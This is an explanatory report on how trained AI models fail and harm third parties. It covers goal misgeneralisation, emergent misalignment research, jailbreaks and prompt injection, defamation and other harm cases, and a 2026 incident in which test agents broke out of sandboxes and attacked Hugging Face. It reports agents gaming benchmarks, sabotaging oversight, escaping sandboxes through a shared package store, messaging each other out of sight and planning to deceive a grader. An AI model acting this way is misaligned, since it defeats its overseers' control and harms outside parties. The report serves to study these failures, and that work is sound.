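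More time or better tools would help the judges, so this is partly a problem of money. Choosing the judges is a separate problem. If the furniture company trains its agent on customers' satisfaction ratings, a customer may give five stars to a quick, confident reply even when it contains a stranger's address. A reward based on users' approval doesn't count harm to third parties, who give no ratings, unless the developer adds a separate penalty for it.

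### Learning the wrong rule from the right reward

Even a correct reward does not settle how a model behaves. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this with a simple video game, CoinRun, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). An agent earned its reward by reaching a coin in levels full of obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still jumping over the obstacles expertly.

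The researchers had rewarded exactly what they wanted. But "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in training favoured the first rule over the second. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. It differs from an ordinary failure on unfamiliar inputs because the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal.

Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer. This is a good remedy if the developer has noticed the coincidence, which is easy in a game with one coin. But a language model's training data contain a great many features that usually occur together, and no one has a list of them. For example, nearly everyone who asks the furniture company about an order placed it or will receive it. A model trained on the company's old correspondence could learn to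 give order details only to the person entitled to them, or to anyone who asks, and both rules produce the same letters until a stranger asks.

### Emergent misalignment

Training that seems to concern only one subject can make a model depart from its developers' intentions in surprising ways. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known case in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with a reply that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the replies did not warn them.

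Betley and colleagues then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as how to make money quickly. Some answers recommended violence, and some called for eradicating humanity. The training examples contained nothing of the kind. The researchers named the effect *emergent misalignment*. They found it in several models, most strongly in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

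The share of misaligned answers depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) point out that it was 20% on eight questions the team had chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how far the effect spread. Even so, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions before the extra training.

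*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control conditions that help to narrow down the cause. One group of models was fine-tuned on the same requests with secure code in reply, and did not become broadly misaligned. Another group was fine-tuned on the insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. These models also seemed unaffected. So neither fine-tuning on code nor the flawed code alone was enough to cause broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that it matters whether the reply implies bad intentions towards the user.

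The training data doesn't have to be code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the effect with wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurdly wrong advice, and a developer is more likely to overlook it.

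Wang and colleagues also found the effect with reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes a chain of thought, whenever an automatic grader judged its answer to be inaccurate. The model saw only scores for its own answers, not examples of bad answers written by someone else, but it still became more misaligned on unrelated questions. A badly designed reward might therefore affect behavior well beyond the task it scores. In a more realistic test, where models could exploit loopholes in coding tasks, Wang and colleagues found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

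### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, using two training runs for each. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both above 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned in both runs.

Other training data affect smaller models more. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27% of out-of-domain prompts after narrow medical training, 35% after financial training and 27% after training about sports. In Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, eight open models went through 13 kinds of fine-tuning. For each of eight unwanted behaviours, the team calculated

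Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A Δ of 0 means no change, and a Δ of 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. The average Δ ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The largest model in this group has 70 billion parameters, and training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's result. But the training did increase discrimination, which the eight questions did not detect.

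The two most recently released models in the group were the least affected. This could be progress, but Domingues and colleagues offer a technical explanation for Qwen3.8-27B. Their fine-tuning method changes only some of a model's parameters, and because of this model's unusual design, it left an important part of most layers unchanged. Ministral's score is also hard to interpret, because the model lost general ability too, and some of its bad answers may have been incompetent rather than malicious.

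Emergent misalignment is therefore a real but uneven effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. This sensitivity suggests that the effect will occur less often by accident, but it also makes the effect harder to predict in a particular case.

### Disagreement about the cause

One explanation is that a model learns many characters from its pre-training text, and that narrow training on bad replies strengthens the villainous ones. Wang and colleagues found internal features that fit this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such features to web text about villainous characters and domination. The later discussion of interpretability covers whether anyone can use these features to control the model.

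In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that models give evil answers after harmful training because of ordinary generalisation, not a switch to an evil character. On their account, the effect is strongest on questions that resemble the training data. Before the harmful training, they recorded the original model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and used them to calculate how far each test question lay from the centre of the training data. After the training, closer questions tended to draw more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and evil answers was −0.73, where −1 would mean a perfect ordering.

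Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, also changed the effect considerably, even though the content stayed the same. For example, rewriting the medical and similar advice as code made misalignment much rarer.

This is the best evidence so far that the spread of misalignment can be predicted. However, Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, so the correlation probably overstates how well their method predicts scores on single questions. The method also starts from data already known to be harmful. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a model's activations before narrow training help to predict its alignment scores afterwards. Domingues and colleagues still call the cause an open question, because supporters of each explanation have tested it on different models and data.

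### Reversing it, or hiding it

Several remedies look easy. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code, on their test questions, with 200 harmless examples. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, so that stopping earlier avoided the problem. In five of the seven runs where the effect appeared, the model could keep at least 90% of what it had learned. (What it had learned, in this experiment, was to write insecure code.)

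*An Emergent Mirage* casts doubt on one of the quickest recoveries from misalignment, in which a few well-behaved examples seemed to erase it almost at once. The apparent recovery was largely due to a difference in length between the good and bad examples. When the researchers matched the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious problem. They mixed the insecure code with harmless conversations, as might happen if bad examples got into a large training set. They then asked the usual eight questions, both alone and with an instruction to answer in a format that resembled the coding examples.

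| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned, question alone | Misaligned, code-like format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Someone who asked only the plain questions would have concluded that the harmless data had worked. In a similar experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on recipes. The fish recipes, a fifth of the total, contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

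Training on harmless data afterwards worked much better than mixing it in. With 10,000 such examples, the rate in the code-like format fell to 0.41%, although this was still about ten times the rate without the cue. Testing in a setting that resembles the suspect data also matters a great deal, but a developer who does not know which data are suspect has no obvious setting to choose.

### Why refusals do not cover every input

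Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a serious crime. A model learns this from examples and has to generalize to requests that were not among them, so it will answer some harmful requests. It also refuses some harmless requests because they resemble forbidden ones.

Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt gave two general reasons for such failures in *Jailbroken* (2023). Models are trained for several aims at once, and being helpful can conflict with refusing. Safety training also covers fewer areas than pre-training, so a model can have skills in areas where it has learned little about when to withhold them. To *jailbreak* a model is to deliberately get around its refusals.

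Someone who keeps trying can make a model fail even if its failure rate is low. If a model wrongly complies with one in 1,000 disguised requests, and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attackers may do better because they learn from their failures. A failure rate measured on ordinary customers is therefore little help in predicting how often attackers will succeed.

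Developers can train a model on the attacks they find, which makes those attacks less likely to work. The second update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) describes advances in this *adversarial training*, in selecting training data and in monitoring systems as they run. It also reports that three leading developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone build a biological weapon. These developers evidently did not want to rely only on the models having learned to refuse such requests.

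### Instructions from outsiders

Agents have a further weakness because they read text that neither their developer nor their user wrote. An outsider can place instructions in a web page, document or email, and an agent that reads the text may follow them, even if the user only asked for a summary. Researchers call this *prompt injection*.

Ordinary software can keep commands and data in separate channels, so that a customer's name does not run as a program. A language model receives the company's instructions, the customer's message and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens. Markers can show where each part comes from, and developers can train the model to obey some parts and treat others only as information. But the model learns this distinction from examples, as a tendency with the same gaps as a learned refusal.

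If the furniture company's agent reads a courier's website to check a delivery, whoever controls the text on that site can try to influence the agent. The limits on access described earlier help here too, since an agent that can see only one order cannot send out the whole customer list.

### What better training has achieved

Training makes many unwanted behaviours rarer. The best recent evidence that it can do this across a range of behaviours is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley. The study covers ten failures, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, hallucination, deception and the disclosure of personal information.

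The researchers gave each failure to a team of five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour and received a score on three to five benchmarks. Then it tried again, for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

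share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so they couldn't make up for failure on one benchmark with success on another. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the unwanted behaviour in nearly all the longer, simulated conversations. But the improvement was often far from complete. On sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken beliefs, the standard teams in two comparisons closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

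Twenty-eight safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favours the agents because, unlike the researchers, they could revise their methods after seeing the scores, and Chen and colleagues picked the best of roughly 150 attempts.

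In a test closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and with about 2,400 examples, this version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version came within seven points of the released model with far less data, at least on what the audit measured.

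The study also gives a small example of goal misspecification. The agents' reward was a benchmark score, and Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. In others, agents imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden step. The study does not report any of these attempts as a successful method.

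Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the main limit is that their agents need a benchmark to improve on, and a new or very rare failure has none. The study therefore supports the claim that developers can reduce a failure they have found and can measure, but it provides much less support for the claim that they can train away failures in general.

Failures that take a long time to appear are also harder to correct through training. The agents in this study could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and that developers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. If the furniture company's agent began to issue unauthorised refunds only after several days of work, its developer would have to wait that long to test each remedy, and could try far fewer. Training for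 good conduct may therefore improve more slowly than training for skill, where feedback is easier to get.

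## How does harm reach people who never used the model?

Training leaves a model with failures that its developer has not found or cannot remove. Such a failure harms a third party only if somebody relies on the faulty output, for instance by believing a false sentence or installing bad code. The harm often happens only partly because the developer could not predict the output. In some cases the developer knew about the problem but had too little control to stop it. In others a user wanted the harmful result, or a company used a model for work it was not reliable enough to do. Better prediction would help much less in these cases.

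A model can mislead its own users as well as third parties. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and its answer wrongly stated that he could claim the discount after his flight. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him. Moffatt had used the system himself, was the airline's customer, and had a screenshot of the answer, all advantages that third parties usually lack.

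### False statements about people and firms

In September 2024, employees of Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, read on Google that the state's attorney general was suing their company for deceptive sales practices, though no such lawsuit existed. The claim was in an AI Overview, a summary by Google's model that appears with the search results. The complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) reproduces the text.

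The summary linked to four sources. One was the attorney general's announcement of a lawsuit against other solar businesses, and another was a news story about that lawsuit. According to Wolf River's complaint, neither mentions the company. The model had apparently applied an accusation against those other businesses to Wolf River.

The details of the false claim varied with the search. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes one version in which the attorney general sued in 2022 and another in which he sued in March 2024. Google's autocomplete also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name. Google says these suggestions reflect real searches, so customers who looked into the rumour may have helped to spread it.

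Because of the summary, one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract and a non-profit organisation withdrew from projects worth $174,000. Wolf River's chief executive also said competitors had repeated the claim to potential clients. The cancelled contracts the company has listed total about $388,000, but it claims to have lost $24.7 million in 2024 and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The listed contracts are good evidence that customers believed the summary, but they do not establish the larger sums.

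A federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026 because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court, according to *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The ruling did not address whether Google is responsible for the statement.

Google could have predicted that its summaries would sometimes confuse one company with another, though not that they would produce this particular sentence. After Wolf River sued, the main problem was Google's weak control over the summaries. Google said it had acted quickly to fix the mistake, but PPC Land reports that a search in November 2025, eight months after the lawsuit began, still produced the claim.

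The Munich regional court found that a Google AI Overview had confused two Munich publishers with disreputable companies and had drawn connections that none of the linked pages contained, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026). PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a search still returned a similar answer after the publishers sent Google a formal legal warning. The court ordered Google to stop spreading the claims. The ruling is not final, and Google plans to appeal, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle.

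A newspaper can correct a false article by editing one page, but Google may find it hard to remove a false claim from its AI Overviews even when it wants to. An overview can change from one search to the next, and blocking it for one wording of a search may not block it for others.

A false statement does much less damage when its reader checks it. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit. ChatGPT first displayed a warning that it could not open the link to the document, then produced a summary which wrongly stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Riehl found within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

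Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia judge ruled against him on 19 May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that he had not shown that Riehl believed the output. The court also cited an expert who put part of the blame on Riehl's prompting and his choice to ignore the warnings, according to Dori (2025), in *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*. This kind of failure was predictable, because a model that has learned to guess may do so when it cannot read the document. Wolf River's customers had less reason than Riehl to be suspicious, because the summary they read came with links that appeared to support it.

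Careless publication can also spread a false statement to a wide audience. PPC Land reports that an Indian news outlet used a chatbot to produce an article falsely stating that the Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning was facing trial for sexual misconduct. Microsoft's MSN portal displayed the article with his photograph. An editor who checked the story before publication could have stopped it without knowing how the model worked.

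### Decisions about applicants and patients

When an employer uses software to screen job applications, the applicants do not choose whether it assesses them. Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs through systems supplied by the software company Workday, alleges that its screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday denies this. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed him to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. The tools at issue may not be general-purpose models, but a language model that ranks CVs could harm applicants in the same way.

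Employers have trouble noticing such errors because they see how well the people they hired perform but rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done. A screening tool could turn away many good applicants and still look successful. But an employer can compare rejection rates between groups before relying on the tool. If Mobley's allegations are correct, then careless deployment was at least as much the cause as unpredictability.

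When a clinic uses AI to write up appointments, the model's errors can affect patients who never used it. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's speech-recognition model, Whisper, and found that about 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these inventions, 38% included harmful content, such as made-up violence. The study did not measure whether such errors injured patients.

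OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in high-risk settings, but the Associated Press reported in October 2024 that tens of thousands of clinicians were using a transcription tool based on it. The AP also reported that the tool's maker, Nabla, deleted the original audio to protect patients' data, so nobody could compare a doubtful sentence with what the patient had said. A clinic can't predict which sentence will be false, but it can know the approximate error rate and keep the recording until a doctor has checked the notes.

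### Conversations that come before violence

Some users have harmed other people after long conversations with a chatbot. In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions over several months, including his belief that she was using a printer to spy on him.

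If these allegations are correct, nobody could have predicted the killing from the model alone, but OpenAI already knew that its model could agree with users too readily. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, for that reason. The alleged cause is therefore weak control over a known tendency. It is still difficult to show that the conversations caused the killing, because a person with severe delusions may become violent without a chatbot.

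British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns both a decision by people and a model's behaviour. In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge killed two relatives at home and then five students and an education assistant at a school. The province sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 21 September, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The province accuses them of negligence, of supplying a defective product and of "aiding and abetting a mass shooting".

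Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* describes the alleged events. OpenAI flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. Its reviewers judged the risk credible and recommended telling the authorities, but the company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold for reporting. OpenAI closed the account, but the shooter continued on a second one. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police.

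OpenAI has cited the shooter's privacy as a reason for its decision not to report. Reporting every user whom an automatic system flags for violent conversations could also send the police many harmless people. If one in 10,000 flagged users would go on to attack someone (an invented figure), the police would receive reports on 9,999 harmless people for each attacker. But this objection to reporting is weaker if, as the province alleges, human reviewers had read the shooter's conversations and found a credible risk. The reviewers would have been choosing from a far smaller group than everyone the system had flagged.

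On this account, the shooter acted deliberately, OpenAI had weak control over a banned user, and its leaders rejected a warning from their own staff. The unpredictability of the model's output matters less here than in the other cases, though it is more relevant to the province's separate allegation that ChatGPT reinforced the shooter's violent ideas. OpenAI had not responded to the complaint when Tom's Hardware reported on it.

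### Code in other people's software

Programmers build software largely from *packages*, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public collections. A language model that writes code sometimes recommends a package that does not exist. An attacker can then publish a malicious package under that name and wait for programmers to install it. If one does, the attack can harm people whose data the finished software holds, even if they never used the model.

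In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues measured how often 16 models recommended software packages that did not exist, using 576,000 pieces of code the models had generated. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each. Of the invented names, 43% reappeared in all ten runs and 39% in none.

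The repeated names are partly predictable, which helps attackers choose which names to register. This can also help defenders, because the operator of a package collection can run the same prompts and block the names before attackers register them.

In an experiment he described in 2024, the security researcher Bar Lanyado showed how a model's mistake can spread to other people. He registered a package under a name that models had repeatedly invented, and people downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months. The name also appeared in installation instructions published by the technology company Alibaba. The package did no damage because it was empty. The mistake would not have spread if the people who copied the name had checked where the package came from.

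### Sexual images made without consent

Sometimes a model harms a third party by producing what its user asked for. Image models can turn a photograph of a clothed person into a sexual one. The person in the photograph can be harmed without having an account or knowing that the model exists.

In January 2026 the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. She alleges that users had its model Grok make sexual images from ordinary photographs of her, and that the company failed to stop this after she complained. In such a case, the developer fails to control what users can do with the model. Unpredictability explains little, since the user intends the result and the developer can easily foresee that users will ask for it.

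Minnesota passed a law in 2026 against such "nudification" tools, and xAI sued to overturn it on free-speech grounds. According to FOX 9's *Minnesota sued over nudification law by Elon Musk-led AI company*, xAI argues that it already prohibits nudified images, has extensive technical blocks and has sued users who got around them. State senator Erin Maye Quade, a sponsor of the bill, replied that the law only requires companies to turn the function off. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that a federal judge declined to suspend the ban.

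The two sides disagree about where control should lie. A rule against misuse, backed by lawsuits, takes effect mostly after someone has made an image. Removing the function prevents the image from being made, just as withholding an order record prevents the furniture company's agent from disclosing it. But the function is hard to separate from ordinary photo editing. A model that can change a coat into a summer dress already has much of the skill needed to make these images, so the developer has to decide which requests to refuse and enforce that decision however they are worded.

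### When many services share one model

If two employers screen applicants with different methods, an applicant wrongly rejected by one still has a fair chance with the other. That chance shrinks when both use the same model. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants (again an invented figure).

| | Errors independent | Errors identical |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong rejections per good applicant | 1 | 1 |
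| Share of good applicants whom all ten reject | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

Each employer's error rate is the same in both columns, so no employer would notice a difference. But in the right-hand column, the errors all fall on the same tenth of applicants, who cannot get any of the ten jobs. Real services fall between these two cases, because companies give a shared model different instructions and data, and random sampling adds some variety.

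Choosing different models provides less protection than it would if their errors were unrelated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models to multiple-choice questions. On one dataset, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make similar errors, and so did the most accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

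This weakens a common safeguard, having a second model check the first one's work. If the 60% figure applied to the furniture company's inbox, then in most cases where both models were wrong, they would agree and the check would miss the error. Multiple-choice tests may overstate the problem, since models that write freely can be wrong in many more ways.

Shared errors also make the total amount of harm harder to predict. If a model fails on a proportion p of n replies, and any two failures have a correlation of ρ, then

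variance of the number of failures = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

In the earlier example of 10,000 replies with a 10% failure rate, the standard deviation of the number of failures is 30 if the failures are independent. With a correlation of only 0.1, it rises to about 950, so a company or an insurer might see very few failures one month and thousands the next. One advantage of a common model is that a single correction by its developer can reach every service that uses it.

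### Why third parties are badly placed

A user who distrusts a model can stop using it or check its answers, but someone affected by another person's use of it usually can't do either. Wolf River's customers could have ignored Google's AI Overviews, but the company couldn't make them. The company had also never agreed to Google's terms or accepted some errors in return for quick answers, as a user might.

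Third parties often learn about a false statement only after it has harmed them. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac says he found out about one when a First Nation cancelled his concert, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*. The organisers had seen an AI Overview that falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. He knew why he had lost the concert because they confronted him with the summary. He might never have learned the reason if they had quietly booked someone else.

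People harmed by a model's false statements cannot always undo the damage, even when they know where the statements came from. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (2026) quotes the complaint of a Utah man named Murray, who alleges that Google's AI invented sex-crime allegations against him. He alleges that strangers confronted him in shops, clients left and the people who cleaned his home stopped coming. He also says that when he tried to explain, many people believed Google over him. These claims have yet to be tested. If they are true, a correction by Google would not fully repair the harm, because Google cannot reach everyone who heard the story second-hand.

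Developers often hold the evidence of how their model contributed to a harm. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI shared the logs only with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, after the shooting. Without the logs, neither the province nor the families can fully establish what ChatGPT contributed, though there are good reasons to keep users' conversations private.

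The costs can spread beyond the direct victims. The school in Tumbler Ridge never reopened, and the federal and provincial governments have each committed $100 million to new construction. Taxpayers will pay the full amount unless the province recovers some of it from OpenAI. Whether this cost is an externality of ChatGPT depends on what the chatbot and the company's inaction contributed to the harm, which is disputed.

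Some third parties get a remedy. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot, and PPC Land reports that the company settled in August 2025 and made him an adviser. The summary about MacIsaac no longer appears. Both men were already well known, so they could probably attract attention more easily than a rejected job applicant, who has no comparable audience.

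### What incident databases can and cannot count

Several organisations collect reports of harm involving AI. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, which its editors review, while a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gathers incidents from the news. These collections can show that a kind of harm has happened at least once, and how it happened. For example, a developer that reads about Wolf River can add searches for local businesses to its tests.

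It is tempting to read more into the totals. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, an increase of 56% in a year. To turn such a count into a rate, one would need to know how often people used the systems and what share of the harm anyone reported:

reported incidents = number of uses × harm per use × share reported

Suppose the number of uses doubles from one billion to two billion, harm falls from 10 cases per million uses to 6, and the share of cases reported rises from 1% to 1.5%. Each use would be 40% less likely to cause harm, but reports would rise from 100 to 180, and a reader might conclude that the systems had become more dangerous. Total harm, which matters most to third parties, would still grow by a fifth, from 10,000 cases to 12,000.

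Counts from other sources have the same problem. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, and the state's attorney general called it "only one of 80 known incidents", according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The rate of incidents would be far higher if the agents had run a thousand tasks than if they had run a billion.

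Incidents are also hard to count consistently. British Columbia's lawsuit followed 37 others in the United States over the same shooting, so a count of lawsuits would record 38 cases for one event. A false AI Overview may count as one incident however many people read it. Starbuck, who has also sued Google, alleges that its false statements about him reached 2,843,917 users. *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) explains that this figure came from Google's own AI. Google objected that he was relying on a system whose statements he called unreliable. A Delaware judge let the case proceed in July 2026, but at that stage she had to draw inferences in his favour, so her decision does not confirm the number.

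Reporting is probably least complete for private harms. Bengio and colleagues write that cases of AI-generated fraud, blackmail and intimate imagery are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Victims of intimate imagery may not want to draw attention to it, and many applicants whom a model rejects won't report it because they don't know a model was involved.

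A sample of a system's outputs gives a better estimate than complaints do, because it also includes harmless outputs. In January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a random sample of images that Grok had posted on the social network X to estimate that the model had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Some of these may have shown invented people or people who had consented. Outsiders could draw this sample because the images were public. Only the companies involved have the records needed to sample private chats, medical notes and rejected applications.

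## What happened when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

In most of the cases described so far, the model caused harm only after a person believed a summary, installed a package or asked for an image. An agent with tools can cause harm without anyone doing something like this. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its own agents were responsible.

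Most of what outsiders know comes from two investigations published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote one, the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, wrote the other, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). These three read the agents' messages and chains of thought. When this section describes an agent's belief or motive, it is reporting what the agent wrote there.

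### What OpenAI was testing

ExploitGym is a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each gives an agent a target program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve secret data called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to learn how well a model can hack before deciding what safeguards the model needs. To measure a model's full ability, OpenAI switched off its *classifiers*, separate programs that block dangerous requests in its commercial products.

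METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, a closed environment without a direct internet connection. Programming tools need software packages, so OpenAI let the agents fetch these from an internal store that could connect to the internet. This arrangement was safe only if no agent could misuse the store. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents separate from one another, but many shared the same store and the same credentials for it. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the store's software that gave them access to the internet, and they used the store to leave each other messages.

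Some of the exercises were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them (22%), but these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed in their messages. The agents mostly looked for another way when the intended one failed.

### Warnings from May onwards

The behaviour began two months earlier, on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access to open them, so OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. The agent tried to reach the internet by breaking through the package store and failed, but left a file there. Four days later another agent left a note in the store asking whether anyone had a protein database it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the store,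 and an OpenAI team had noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The run continued until the agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, shut the store down, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

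Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also writes that the leaders in charge of incidents did not understand the significance of the messages between agents at the time.

### The attack

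OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents when the tests resumed. It had replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the old messages, but agents were leaving new ones within about a day. Late on 8 July, an agent assigned an impossible exercise posted a request for help, which started the main message board. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that had used this board by 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

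The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the exercises. According to METR, they could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would check how they got each flag. OpenAI ran no such check, yet hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader they expected. This search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

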